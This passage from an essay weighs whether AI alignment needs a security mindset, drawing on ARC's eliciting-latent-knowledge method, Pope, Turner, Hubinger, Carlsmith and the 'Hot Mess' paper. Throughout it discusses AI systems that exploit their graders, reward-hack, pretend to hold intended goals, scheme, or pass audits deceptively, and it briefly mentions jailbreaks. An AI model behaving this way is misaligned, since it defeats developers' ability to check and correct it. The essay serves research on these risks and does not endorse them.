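Shlegeris's remaining reason is that a solution to a pessimistic version of a problem will also work in easier versions. Cryptographers reason this way. The inventors of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate privately without first meeting to agree on a secret key, assumed that an eavesdropper could read every message the two people sent. Most people don't face such an eavesdropper, but a method that works against one also works against someone who reads only a tenth of the messages, and the designer doesn't have to guess which messages are safe.

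This assumption is a threat model, a statement of what the attacker knows and can do. It is pessimistic but limited, since the eavesdropper can read the messages but can't, for example, watch the sender type. Shlegeris imagines the cryptographer saying that she will either find a method that works in every less pessimistic situation or learn that people need some other way to keep eavesdroppers off the line. Either result would be useful even if she doesn't believe that someone is always listening.

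AI safety researchers make similar assumptions. Some assume that governments and companies won't coordinate, so they look for alignment methods that wouldn't make a developer fall behind less careful rivals. They needn't believe that coordination will fail, because a method that works without it will also work with it. Others study relaxed adversarial training, a proposal for training a model not to misbehave even in situations that nobody can reproduce exactly. They assume they have no tools for reading the model's internal workings, although Shlegeris explains that they expect to have some and want a method that doesn't rely on them.

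The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, turned this into a step-by-step procedure in its 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. In an interview with the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano described his broader aim as an AI that is trying to do what its users want. The ARC report addresses the narrower problem of getting an AI to tell people what it knows when they can't check for themselves. Its main example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. People judge the AI's plans from camera footage, but a thief could tamper with the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there. The AI may be able to predict the theft, and the problem is to train a "reporter", a part of the system that answers questions, to reveal it.

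A researcher playing the "builder" proposes a way of training the reporter, and another, playing the "breaker", describes a situation where it would fail. For instance, the builder might train the reporter on questions that people can answer correctly, hoping that it will learn to be honest in general. The breaker replies that it might instead learn to predict what a person would conclude from the footage. Both kinds of reporter give the same answers in training, so they get the same score. But if there is a fake picture in front of the camera, the reporter that predicts people's conclusions will report that the diamond is safe.

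The builder then has to change the proposal, perhaps by penalizing reporters that take a long time to answer, in the hope that imitating a person takes longer than stating the facts. The breaker only has to describe a plausible case in which imitation is faster, without showing that it is likely. The pair can go through many rounds on paper without training a model.

Separating the two roles also helps because, according to Arbital, people are reluctant to search hard for flaws in their own designs. Arbital quotes Schneier's remark that anyone can create a cipher that he himself can't break. It also describes an exercise in which MIRI had new researchers write a simple program that would do something useful on an imaginary computer with unlimited power or, if they couldn't, one that would destroy the world. Senior researchers then argued about what the program would really do. As in ARC's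 procedure, the imaginary setting lets researchers find a mistake in an idea before anyone can build it.

Christiano had another reason to think that clean statements of a problem are useful. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, summarised in researcher Rohin Shah's newsletter, he suggested that people usually solve a clean algorithmic problem within about ten years or prove it impossible. If that is true of alignment, stating a pessimistic version precisely should lead to a solution or a proof that there isn't one. But this is a generalisation from other fields, and alignment may not be clean enough for it to apply.

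The drawback of this method is that a pessimistic enough assumption can make a solvable problem impossible. A breaker allowed to propose any situation might defeat every proposal, including one that would have worked in practice. Shlegeris allows for this when he replies to the sceptic that researchers should try the hard version until someone convinces them it can't be solved. A counterexample on paper shows that a proposal lacks a guarantee, but a developer deciding whether to use the proposal would still want to know how likely the counterexample is.

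### The argument under the Arbital page

Researchers also have limited time, and whatever they spend on remote flaws they can't spend on other problems. This objection comes up in a discussion below Arbital's page on the AI safety mindset. A critic, the commenter who found it reasonable to assume that maximizers will maximize very well, separates two worries that the page treats as closely related:

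- You optimize a system for X, and you are unhappy when you get X.
- You optimize a system for X, but you get a system that pursues some other goal, Y, and you are unhappy when it achieves Y.

The planner that makes empty backups to win approval is an example of getting X, since the company asked for plans its reviewer would approve. A planner that had come to want control of the company's network, and sought approval only as a means to that, would be pursuing Y. The critic thinks most serious people will accept that pursuing Y is a problem, and perhaps even that it happens generally. But according to the critic, the page asserts without argument that this problem resembles working against an intelligent adversary.

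Someone defending the page replied that its original claim was more modest, that making AI safe is hard for some of the same reasons as cryptography, even though the two aren't exactly alike. When people get what they asked for but dislike it, the similarity is that both fields require foreseeing what a search will find. The designer's ability to explore the options competes with the AI's. If the designer changes the goal to rule out one bad result, the AI may settle on the closest bad result that the new goal still allows, so the designer has to think ahead, as a cryptographer does about an opponent's next move.

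The defender first argues that most obvious training methods would produce a system that pursues Y. Evolution selected humans for passing on their genes, yet humans have no explicit drive to do so and needed scientific training even to understand the criterion. The defender then connects this to security by arguing that a sufficiently advanced system pursuing Y may pretend to pursue X. Developers who have corrected every difference they noticed between X and Y are like programmers who have fixed every security hole they know about. The developers need to write down why they think the remaining differences are harmless and let other people look for mistakes.

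This answers the critic for systems capable enough to pretend, but less fully for the training that produces them. Human evolution shows that selection can miss its target, but evolution has no intent to deceive, and Shlegeris would say the important question at that stage is how often training produces the wrong goal. So the defender has shown that a system with the wrong goal can become an adversary, but not that acquiring the wrong goal is itself like being attacked.

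The critic also objects that while ordinary security usually involves choosing between extra work and a risk of attack, AI safety involves choosing between two ways of failing. Some safety proposals won't work unless AI development takes an unlikely course, or would make AI systems 100 times as expensive to run. Others have flaws that look troubling to someone with a security mindset. The critic works mainly on the practical obstacles and describes MIRI's researchers as more interested in the other flaws. The critic argues that to justify giving those flaws priority, MIRI would have to show that failing to address them means certain failure, or that they are much more likely to cause failure or much easier to fix than the practical obstacles.

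The critic therefore prefers to be "relatively unconservative" for now, and to adopt more of the security mindset once researchers know which approaches might work at all. The critic guesses that this would also have been the right strategy in the early days of cryptography, when the first job was to find practical ways of communicating securely. The comparison supports this strategy only if early mistakes are survivable. Cryptographers had time to learn from the flawed protocols that Anderson and Needham described. The critic expects AI researchers to have time too, and says MIRI's case for urgency relies mostly on predictions of very rapid AI progress that the critic finds implausible.

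## The objection that training has no attacker in it

The critic under the Arbital page doubted that ending up with the wrong goal resembles working against an intelligent adversary. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, developed this objection in detail in 2023, in a reply to a podcast interview in which Yudkowsky had argued that AI was almost certain to end humanity. Pope put the chance at around 5%. He accepts that some parts of AI safety involve clever opponents, but he thinks security is a bad model for training an AI to have good values, because there is usually no opponent looking for flaws in the method.

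Pope's main argument is that a 99% success rate means more in training than in computer security. A defence that blocks 99% of new attacks on a computer will soon block almost none, because attackers adapt to it. A training method that produces an AI with good values 99% of the time doesn't lose its effectiveness in this way, because gradient descent won't adapt to counteract it. Pope therefore considers such a method very close to a full solution. He expects that developers could deal with most of the remaining 1% by training several models, having them check one another, and looking for inputs on which they disagree.

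People do attack AI systems after release. Users of ChatGPT write prompts called jailbreaks, which get the model to break its developer's rules, and Pope concedes that in 2023 the model quickly failed against a clever user. But the user does the searching in these cases. ChatGPT does not steer ordinary conversations towards the prompts that would make it misbehave, and when Pope asked, it appeared to prefer not being jailbroken. (A model's stated preference is weak evidence of what it would do, and Pope notes that these models couldn't yet act to protect themselves.)

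Pope also denies that good values require perfect adversarial robustness, meaning good behaviour even on inputs chosen to cause failure. Enough pain, hunger or exhaustion could make any decent person act badly, yet we don't conclude that nobody has good values. He thinks we should ask whether a person or an AI seeks or avoids the inputs that would corrupt it. People try hard to avoid being tortured into betraying their principles. An AI that knew it had weak spots and didn't want them exploited could take similar precautions. Pope expects such an AI to be far easier to create than one with no weak spots.

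Pope also has more general reasons for distrusting the comparison. Few fields outside security use the security mindset, and he thinks it would be a terrible way to raise children with good values. In security, people can usually tell whether an attack has worked, while alignment researchers often disagree about whether anyone has broken a proposal. In 2001, for example, Bill Hibbard suggested rewarding AIs when people look and sound happy. Yudkowsky objected that such an AI would fill the universe with tiny molecular smiley faces. Pope doubts that the scheme would work, but he doesn't think Yudkowsky's objection refutes it, because the objection assumes that a trained AI will try to maximize its reward.

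### What the 99% measures

Pope's figure is a share of training runs, so someone who uses the method once has a 1% chance of getting an AI with bad values. Over 100 independent runs, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Whether the method is nearly a full solution depends on how much harm one bad AI can do. The developers may be able to recover if the other 99 AIs can help contain it, but a 1% failure rate is much too high if one bad AI can do something irreversible.

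The runs may not be independent, because developers tend to reuse the same data and methods. Failures could then cluster, as they did among the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment. Clustering would lower the chance of having any failure, but when failures did come, there would be fewer good models to catch the bad ones, and Pope's plan to have models check one another would work less well. A company might operate a million copies of one model, but they would count as a single run because they would all have the same values, good or bad.

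A figure of 99% could also describe how often a single AI behaves well, but this is a different claim because an AI that acts in the world helps choose which situations it will face. Suppose the planner from the earlier example behaves badly in 1% of situations. At each step it can move into any of 100 situations, each with an independent 1% chance of being bad. If the planner ignores whether situations are bad, it ends up in a bad one 1% of the time. If it prefers bad situations, it will find one 63% of the time. If it avoids them, it ends up in one only when all 100 are bad, which has probability 10^−200.

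So having more options can make a rare weakness much more dangerous or almost harmless, depending on what the planner is looking for. This supports Pope's emphasis on which way an AI steers, but his argument also requires the AI to know itself well enough to recognise bad situations in advance. If it can't, it fails 1% of the time, as before, and anyone who can recognise those situations can lead it into them.

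### Designs that maximize a verdict

Alex Turner, writing with Garrett Baker in 2022, argued that many proposed designs give an AI the wrong goal. In these designs, an actor proposes plans and a grader scores them. If the developers want diamonds, the grader might estimate how many diamonds each plan will produce. But if the actor's only aim is a high score, a plan that the grader overestimates works as well as one that would really produce the diamonds. So in looking for the best score, the actor is also looking for the grader's mistakes.

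Turner illustrates this with a mother who wants her son to work hard and behave well. In one version, she gets him to care about doing whatever she would evaluate as working hard and behaving well. In the other, he cares about the hard work and good behaviour themselves. The two boys act alike at first, but the first boy gradually learns what affects his mother's judgement, including her crush on the gym teacher, and starts spending time near the gym. If he became clever enough, he might discover that a meaningless scribble on a blackboard would make her rate his day at ten million instead of her usual eight or nine. The second boy has no reason to look for that scribble.

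Turner doesn't think a better grader would fix the design. He was about 95% confident that people would not train a grader secure against an actor of equal ability, and about 90% confident even if the grader were reasonably smarter than the actor. He argues that checking a plan stops being easier than inventing it when the inventor knows how the checker works and writes the plan to fool it. He also points out that an extremely capable actor would exploit the grader whether the task was serving human values, petting dogs or playing tic-tac-toe, so he blames the design rather than the difficulty of the goal.

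The alternative is an AI that cares about diamonds and uses its own estimates to choose among the plans it considers. Its estimates will sometimes be wrong, but a plan that exploited those errors wouldn't get it any more diamonds, so it has no motive to look for one. It also doesn't have to consider every possible plan. Turner imagines the second boy hearing his friends talk about a video game before class, predicting that the conversation will distract him later, and walking away. In another of his examples, a kind man becomes abusive only in one particular holiday home, and if he knows this about himself, he can stay away from it. Turner's later essay *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem* calls robust grading "unnecessary, extremely hard, and unnatural".

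This conclusion draws partly on Yudkowsky, who also says that engineers shouldn't run a search that will hurt them if it succeeds. He and Turner disagree more about how hard it is to avoid such a search. One critic told Turner that giving an AI exactly the right goal is as unrealistic as building a perfect grader. Turner replied that the goal needn't be perfect, since an AI with a decent person's present values could do about as well as one with an idealised version of them. Another reply was that both designs fail if they are far enough from perfect, because the AI with a grader manipulates it and the AI with its own goal competes with people for resources to pursue inhuman values.

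Turner's argument is about what an AI is trying to do once it is trained. He doesn't object to grading an AI's behaviour during training, because he doesn't expect the AI to end up wanting good grades. But a company could recreate the problem even with a well-meaning planner, by asking it for a hundred plans and carrying out the one a reviewer scores highest.

### Search without an enemy

Developers would still have to train an AI to care about the right things, using evaluators that make mistakes. One commenter asked Pope how he accounted for AIs that satisfy the wording of a goal but miss its purpose. Pope replied that the principles that determine how often training produces such behaviour are not adversaries, and that researchers have made enormous progress on the problem.

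He mostly credits pretraining, in which a model learns from a large body of text before developers train it for a particular task. His example is an experiment with the language model RoBERTa. With little pretraining, the model learned shortcuts that happened to fit a small set of examples. With more pretraining, it preferred the linguistic features a person would consider relevant. If progress like this continues, solving one problem won't prompt an opponent to create another.

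The commenter agreed that training isn't trying to trick anyone, but described it as a search through possible programs for one that scores well on the chosen data and measure. The commenter thought most choices of data and measure would lead to a misaligned AI, so developers need the security mindset when they choose them.

Part of the dispute is over the word "adversary". *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies "adversarial" to any optimizer that actively exploits the gap between a measure and its purpose. Its example is a model that human feedback has trained to be agreeable, so that it goes along with ambiguous requests when it should push back. The paper calls the training signal itself the adversary. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) mentions no enemy but describes a similar process, in which manipulating an evaluator becomes a viable way to optimize the score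 if it is easier than doing the task. Pope could accept both descriptions and still deny that anyone is plotting.

Having no plotter does limit which flaws training can find. On Pope's account, reward strengthens whatever thinking led to it, so training can't reinforce a trick that the model never tries. If one plan in 10,000 has an empty backup, as in the earlier example, a million training plans would include about a hundred, giving training plenty of chances to reinforce the habit. A flaw that only one plan in a trillion exploits would probably never come up, unless easier tricks led towards it through gradually rising scores. An attacker who could read the reviewer's instructions might find it directly.

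Pope says that developers can stop an AI from learning bad habits by not rewarding bad actions, though he doesn't claim this is easy. The same commenter asked whether he was proposing to "use the true reward function", which nobody has. Developers can't withhold reward from a bad action if they don't recognize it. The forum post *Training of superintelligence is secretly adversarial* imagines developers who reward an AI for good programs and penalize any security holes they find. If the AI writes a program with a hole they can't detect, they give it full reward, which teaches it to write holes they can't detect.

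The post also describes an experiment in which the biologist Michael Wade repeatedly selected groups of insects for having few adults. Some groups became less fertile, as one might have hoped, but others took longer to develop or ate more of their own eggs and larvae. Wade selected only for the number of adults, so any trait that lowered it could spread, whether or not anyone wanted that trait.

From examples like this, the post argues more generally that learning itself puts pressure on safety assumptions. Its author had earlier suggested that developers might delete dangerous material from the training data, assuming that the AI then couldn't learn it. But a clever enough AI might work out what was missing from what remained. If an assumption like this is false, a better learner is more likely to discover something that depends on its being false, so the developers would be safer with a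 worse learner. The post treats this conflict between learning and safety as adversarial even if the AI means no harm.

A commenter objected that a nuclear reactor built on a false assumption can fail without learning anything, and that an intelligent system might notice a false assumption and ignore it, or even tell people. The author replied that the important assumptions are about learning, such as the assumption that a model trained only to predict text won't learn long-term planning. This answers the point about the reactor better than the point about telling people. A better learner may find out more than its developers intended, but whether it uses that knowledge against them depends on what else training has taught it.

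Developers also search when they train a model, test it, change something if it fails, and repeat until it passes. Suppose a test passes every good model and catches 99% of bad ones. If half of all training runs produce a good model, the first model to pass has a 99% chance of being good. But if the method never produces a good model, the developers have a 63% chance of passing a bad one within 100 independent attempts. Retesting is therefore most dangerous when good models are rare. The danger grows if each change removes only the symptoms that the test can detect, because the test will catch a smaller share of bad models each round. Even without an attacker, a safety test can become less effective over time, much as Pope says computer defences do.

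### Ability and incentive

How strongly training pushes an AI to exploit its evaluators depends on the training method. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* rates five approaches by the main AI system's ability and incentive to exploit the helper system that trains or checks it. The essay calls these ratings subjective, and they are not based on an experiment.

| Approach | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
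|---|---|---|---|
| Training on a learned reward model, which predicts what people would approve | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight, in which AI helpers assist people in judging difficult work | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation of human examples | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, then amplification by letting the model consult copies of itself | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing with tests or tools that inspect the model | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

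Learned rewards and scalable oversight rate high on incentive because training pushes the helper's score up. People can correct the helper's mistakes as they notice them, but the main system may find new ones faster than people can correct them, or learn to fool the people too. According to the essay, the "adversary" might in practice be a relatively stupid optimization process such as gradient descent.

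Imitation creates much less pressure because the model only has to match its examples. The nearest equivalent to exploiting the evaluator would be copying the examples too closely, which is fairly harmless according to the essay. But imitation tops out at around human performance. Amplification is meant to go further by letting the model query copies of itself. The model has a lot of information about its own weaknesses, which explains the high rating for ability, but its goal is to get useful answers, so it has reason to avoid questions that would make a copy fail. Even so, one bad answer could introduce errors into the rest of the work.

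The main system may have little information about which tests an auditing tool will run. It is still under some pressure to pass them if developers use the results to decide whether to abandon a training run or change its settings. The essay compares this to repeatedly adjusting a model until it does well on a supposedly independent test set. A model that understood its situation and had long-term aims might also try to pass a final audit that played no part in its training.

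If these ratings are about right, Pope's objection is stronger for imitation than for training on learned rewards. Developers would then face a difficult choice, because imitation is safer but struggles to produce an AI better than its human examples.

### An adversary that training creates

Pope and his critics agree that a misaligned AI is an adversary once it exists. He told the commenter that such an AI would be "thinking back", and that the security mindset would then be appropriate. But he doesn't think the possibility of building one makes today's training adversarial. Like Yudkowsky, he wants to avoid creating a hostile intelligence, but he thinks this is much easier than Yudkowsky does. Shlegeris's distinction between the training process and the model it produces is consistent with this agreement.

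They disagree about whether the adversary could appear before training ends. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), the paper by Hubinger and colleagues that Shlegeris drew on, considers how developers might keep training from producing a deceptive model. Developers might train the model on a very wide range of deliberately difficult situations. For every wrong goal that training could reach more easily than the right one, they would need a situation where the two goals conflict and the model has an incentive to follow the right one.

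To show how hard this could get, Hubinger and colleagues suppose that training reaches goals with shorter descriptions more easily. There are about 2^n binary descriptions shorter than n bits. If the right goal takes 20 bits to describe, it has up to about a million simpler alternatives, and if it takes 30 bits, up to about a billion. Not all of these descriptions would specify a real goal, and one situation could rule out many at once, so the count is only an upper limit on the developers' work. They also worry that detecting such a model might require a training process that is better at finding problems than the model is at hiding them.

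Pope doubts that gradient descent is likely to create a model like this. He says the arguments for it rely on poor analogies with evolution and unproven claims about which models training favours. He also thinks a hidden optimizer would have few ways to influence its own training, and asks whether a person's visual cortex could become deceptive about its job of modelling what the person sees. The commenter answered that this would be strange for vision, but that higher-level parts of the mind do sustain self-serving stories. These arguments don't settle how often training would produce such a model, but if it happened even occasionally, the failed runs would contain the kind of opponent that the 99% argument leaves out.

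### Rejecting bad options

In a more recent essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks how human-like an AI's motives must be for it to be safe. He wrote it as a critique of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, shortly before joining the AI company Anthropic. He accepts that an AI trying to optimize the whole future would need almost exactly the right values, because extreme optimization can turn a small error into a disaster. But he thinks developers should aim instead for an AI that follows instructions and rejects any option to go rogue, such as resisting shutdown or seizing power.

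Carlsmith thinks rejecting rogue options is more like labelling pictures of cats than like searching for the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier with a strange concept of a cat can still label most new photographs correctly, even if an adversary may be able to fool it. Searching for the most cat-like image would be much more likely to expose the flaws in that concept. Similarly, an honest person usually rules out lies and then chooses among the remaining options on other grounds, without looking for the most honest action possible. So an AI with a slightly odd concept of honesty might still reject the rogue options that matter.

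His argument adds a reason why imperfect training might be good enough. It also fits Turner's advice, because the AI isn't trying to maximize the verdict of its own honesty test. But many useful AIs will have long-term tasks, and Carlsmith acknowledges that pursuing these puts pressure on any rules in the way. An AI that won't lie may find a harmful plan that involves no lying, and the more plans it can carry out, the more likely one is to get past its rules. So he wants developers to limit an AI's options as well as shape its motives, and he is more hopeful about AIs of intermediate ability than about superintelligence.

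Carlsmith says he is very worried about scheming, in which an AI behaves well to mislead its developers about what it will do later, but he treats it as a separate problem. He thinks relying on a superintelligence with strange motives would be extremely dangerous even without scheming. He also suggests keeping some attempts to provoke bad behaviour out of training and using them only to check the result. This would give developers evidence that training had not directly optimized, but they would lose this advantage if they kept changing the model until it passed.

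## The case for weighing likely failures instead

Pope and Carlsmith argue about whether training will produce an opponent. Other critics object to setting priorities by worst-case reasoning, and would have engineers spend their limited time on the failures most likely to do harm. Some study the errors of AI models and expect AI systems to fail mostly by blundering, as in an industrial accident. Others work in computer security and have seen precautions accumulate against attacks that rarely happen.

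### Accidents in which every part works

The spare-parts calculation is based on the assumption that accidents happen when parts break. Nancy Leveson, who ran the 1986 experiment on redundant programs with John Knight, later argued that this view is too narrow. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), she distinguishes reliability, which means that a part does what its specification requires, from safety, which means that the whole system avoids unacceptable losses. A system of reliable parts can still be unsafe, because parts that work as specified can interact badly.

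One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in December 1999. The spacecraft was never recovered, but investigators identified a probable cause. Sensors in the landing legs were meant to detect touchdown so that the software could switch off the engines. When the legs unfolded, well above the surface, the movement probably made the sensors send a brief false signal. The software stored the signal and switched off the engines when the lander was still about 40 metres up. Engineers knew that the sensors could behave this way, but the software's requirements didn't mention it. The software met those requirements, and a second program written to them would have switched off the engines too.

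Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Each controller in a system, whether a person or software, acts on a model of the thing it controls. If the model is wrong, the controller may leave out a necessary command, give a harmful one, or give the right one at the wrong time or for the wrong length of time. Analysts who use her method start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which commands could cause them and under what conditions, and write constraints that rule those commands out.

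The planner could cause such an accident without anything malfunctioning. Suppose it proposes to copy the customer database overnight and delete the original at 6 a.m. The reviewer confirms that the copy comes before the deletion. The network pauses large transfers when traffic is heavy, as its designers intended, and one busy night the copy is only half finished at six. An analyst who started by asking how the data could be lost would have made the deletion wait until the copy was complete, without needing a theory of the planner's motives.

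This is close to what Yudkowsky recommends, since it removes an assumption instead of estimating how often the assumption fails. Leveson includes a worst case in her definition of a hazard, which is a system state that will lead to a loss under the worst environmental conditions. In 2014 she and William Young proposed using the same approach in computer security, so that organisations would start from the losses they can't accept instead of a list of possible attackers. Safety engineers therefore have reasons to look beyond failure rates even when they face no attacker.

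Her method still needs someone to predict how the planner will behave. Busy nights and long copies coincide by chance. But if training has rewarded the planner for getting its plans approved, those plans will contain more of the harmful combinations that the reviewer tends to overlook than chance alone would produce.

### Consistent errors and random ones

Leveson's accidents come from the way parts fit together. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, examined the errors of single AI models, in research from a fellowship programme run by Anthropic. They wanted to know whether models fail by consistently pursuing the wrong goal or by being a "hot mess" whose actions don't serve any goal. To measure this they borrowed a formula from statistics:

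error = bias² + variance

When a model attempts the same task repeatedly, bias is the part of its error that stays the same, and variance is the part that changes between attempts. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". It ranges from 0, where the model makes the same error every time, to 1, where its errors have no consistent direction.

A multiple-choice question with four options shows how this works. One way to score it is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's answer and the correct one, so that a right answer scores 0 and a wrong one scores 2. If the correct answer is A and a model always picks B, its error is 2, all of it bias. If another model picks A 40% of the time and each of the other options 20% of the time, its average error is 1.2, made up of 0.48 bias and 0.72 variance. Its error-incoherence is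 60%. (The paper's main results use a related measure, and the Brier score gave similar ones.)

The researchers tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family, which were at the frontier in the summer of 2025. The tasks included graduate-level science questions, general knowledge, repairs to real software, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept changes to its goals. Each model usually attempted each question at least 30 times. On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher when models reasoned longer or took more actions.

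Harder questions tend to need more reasoning, so difficulty could explain this pattern. Hägele and colleagues therefore also compared attempts at the same question. The longer half had substantially higher error-incoherence than the shorter half, although both were about equally accurate.

The results for model size were mixed. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though this trend was noisy. The researchers also trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. As these models got larger, bias fell much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

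Redundancy works well against random errors. In an experiment that averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, and bias didn't change. But averaging can't help after a planner has taken an irreversible action, such as deleting a database.

Hägele and colleagues conclude in a summary of the work that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents. They imagine an AI that means to run a nuclear power plant but "gets distracted reading French poetry", and the plant melts down. If most failures are like that, engineers who treat each one as the result of a directed search will waste time looking for a hidden aim behind a mistake that might not happen on a second attempt.

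However, they don't conclude that search is harmless. They think researchers should worry relatively more about reward hacking, scoring well on the evaluator's measure without doing what it was meant to capture. They believe the goals in their own tasks were well specified, but they worry that where a training goal is wrong, it will become the main source of error as more capable models make fewer other mistakes. So they give more weight to a planner that has learned to make empty backups than to a planner with a secret goal of controlling the network.

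### What the measure leaves out

A post by RobertM on the forum LessWrong, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that the share of a model's error that comes from variance reveals little about whether the model can pursue a goal. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, yet it would make hardly any errors and might be very good at achieving its goals. A rock would count as perfectly coherent because it does the same thing every time. RobertM also says that in most of the experiments, larger models were at least as coherent as smaller ones. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the researchers, replied that the team had revised the summary to make clear that the measure is separate from how often models fail and from how consistent they are when they succeed.

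Another post, *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper*, questions the finding about long reasoning. For many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning could justify more of the answer options than a short one. Answers would then vary more after longer reasoning because of the questions, regardless of the model.

In *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026), Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. They add that even a coherent model may vary its answers if the question is ambiguous or the model has no preference. They wrote 175 questions intended to avoid both problems, asked each model every question 20 times, and had an AI judge sort the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Models that researchers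 had trained on narrow material, such as insecure code, contradicted themselves much more, and one gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. A low score doesn't prove that a model is coherent, and 20 attempts can easily miss a rare contradiction. But the result suggests that some of the inconsistency in earlier studies came from the questions.

A further difficulty with using error-incoherence to rule out search is that it can be high even when every failure is the same. If the planner writes an honest plan 90% of the time and the same empty backup the other 10%, its error-incoherence under the Brier score is 90%. More generally, if a model makes one particular mistake with probability p and is otherwise right, variance accounts for a fraction 1 − p of its error, so a rarer trick looks more random.

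The error measurements may miss tricks that work. On the software repairs, the researchers measured error by the automatic tests that a model's code failed, so code that used tricks to pass every test would count as correct.

Random behaviour can also give a search a wider range of plans to choose from, including ones that the reviewer misjudges. This can happen when a company asks the planner for a hundred plans and keeps the highest-scoring one, if the plans vary a lot between attempts. Even if the planner is erratic, the selection procedure can consistently favour plans that the reviewer scores highly.

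### Security experts against worst-case thinking

Schneier named the security mindset in 2008, but he doesn't think people should act on every failure they can imagine. In *Worst-Case Thinking Makes Us Nuts, Not Safe*, Schneier (2010) recalls a security conference where a moderator asked a panel of experts for their nightmare scenarios. His own was that people keep talking about their nightmare scenarios. He defines worst-case thinking as imagining the worst possible outcome and acting as if it were certain.

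He has four objections to worst-case thinking. It counts what might go wrong and ignores the benefits. It assumes anyone who wants to act must first prove that disaster is impossible. It can support either side of an argument, since a new nuclear plant might melt down, but without one a country might run short of power and collapse into anarchy. And it rewards ignorance, because the less people know, the more room they have to imagine disasters.

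Many of Schneier's examples involve terrorists, who are intelligent and malicious and look for weaknesses, but he still wants people to estimate probabilities. So having an adversary doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst. Yudkowsky's argument also depends on the claim that search makes the bad outcome likely, or that the outcome would be bad enough to matter even if it were unlikely. Schneier also says that people who propose a change should have to justify it. By that rule, the developer of a powerful new AI system would have to justify it, though the developer could answer that doing without the system has drawbacks too.

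Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, explains why precautions accumulate. A break-in shows that a system is insecure, but we can never observe that a system is secure, because a break-in may come later. We therefore can't refute the claim that a measure is necessary, since we would have to observe a secure system that lacks it. New attacks can add to the list of measures considered necessary, but no observation can remove one. Herley had used a password of six lower-case letters at a large online retailer for fifteen years without trouble, but even this doesn't refute the claim that someone will guess it.

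It can also be impossible to follow all the measures at once. Someone who gives each of 100 accounts its own random 40-bit password has to remember 4,000 bits of password and another 525 to know which password goes with which account, which is like memorising the first 1,362 digits of pi. Users have to leave something out, but they can't decide what from claims that are untestable. Herley cites a survey of 231 security experts who disagreed greatly about which advice was important.

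His argument also shows a drawback of Yudkowsky's method. When Coral stops relying on the assumption that nobody can read the password file, she starts designing for an attacker who can. If a designer wrongly assumes that attackers can't do something, a successful attack will expose the mistake. But nothing will show her that she has overestimated them, so she may keep maintaining a defence she doesn't need.

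Herley suggests stating when a measure should make a visible difference. If the planner's overseers say a person must inspect every plan, the company could slip in a hundred plans with empty backups and compare how many get through with and without the inspection. If the inspection made no difference, that would be a reason to stop inspecting for that flaw.

Herley also recognises that years without an attack provide limited evidence of a defence's value. Passengers have the same experience with or without lifeboats until the ship sinks. If an attack hits one user in a million each year, showing that a defence reduces it would probably require observing millions of users for several years. He accepts that leaving out any defence might be an unacceptable risk for very valuable targets. He adds that waste is less serious when most of the effort comes once, as with a mathematical proof, than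 when it recurs, as with rules that people must follow every day. Worst-case assumptions are easier to justify in the initial design than in a growing list of daily checks.

The claim that a safeguard is sufficient is easier to test, because one successful attack refutes it. But if that attack causes an irreversible loss, the developer learns of the mistake too late to correct it.

### Fraud that a shop can afford

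Payment companies and online shops face real criminals every day, and they budget for some fraud losses. They could stop almost all fraud by refusing any payment that looked slightly unusual, but they would also turn away many honest customers.

Suppose a shop takes a million orders a year, making $10 on each honest order and losing $40 on each fraudulent one. If 0.1% of orders are fraudulent, fraud costs the shop $40,000 a year. A stricter check might stop 80% of the fraud and save $32,000. But if it also rejected 0.5% of honest orders, the shop would lose about $50,000 in profit, so it would do better without the stricter check.

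The shop can do this even though thieves adapt. If they find a trick that raises the fraud rate to 1%, fraud will cost the shop $400,000 a year. A check that still stopped 80% of it would save $320,000, and the shop should then introduce it. Until then, the shop only has to notice any increase and respond before the losses become ruinous. It usually can, because each order puts only a limited amount at risk and cardholders complain about payments they didn't make.

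This is probably the best example of average-case reasoning against a deliberate enemy, but that reasoning depends heavily on losses being small and visible. A one-in-25,000 chance each year of losing $1 billion also has an expected cost of $40,000 a year, but the loss would bankrupt the shop. An insurer could spread that risk across many shops, but no insurer could spread a loss that fell on everyone at once, the kind Yudkowsky fears.

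The shop also knows its fraud rate from past orders. Developers have no record of how often a new kind of AI system fails, and a rate measured on an older system may not hold for one that searches harder. Schneier would point out that not knowing the rate isn't evidence that it's high. Developers can start a record by giving the planner small jobs where mistakes do little harm, though they would learn less from it about jobs where a mistake could be permanent.

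### Asking for a demonstration

In online forum debates about AI risk, some participants argued that Yudkowsky's followers had misunderstood security culture. They cited security researchers' blunt rule that anyone who claims to have found a flaw should produce a proof of concept (a working demonstration) or leave. Without this rule, they said, people can list everything that might go wrong and take credit when a few of their warnings come true, while everyone forgets the rest.

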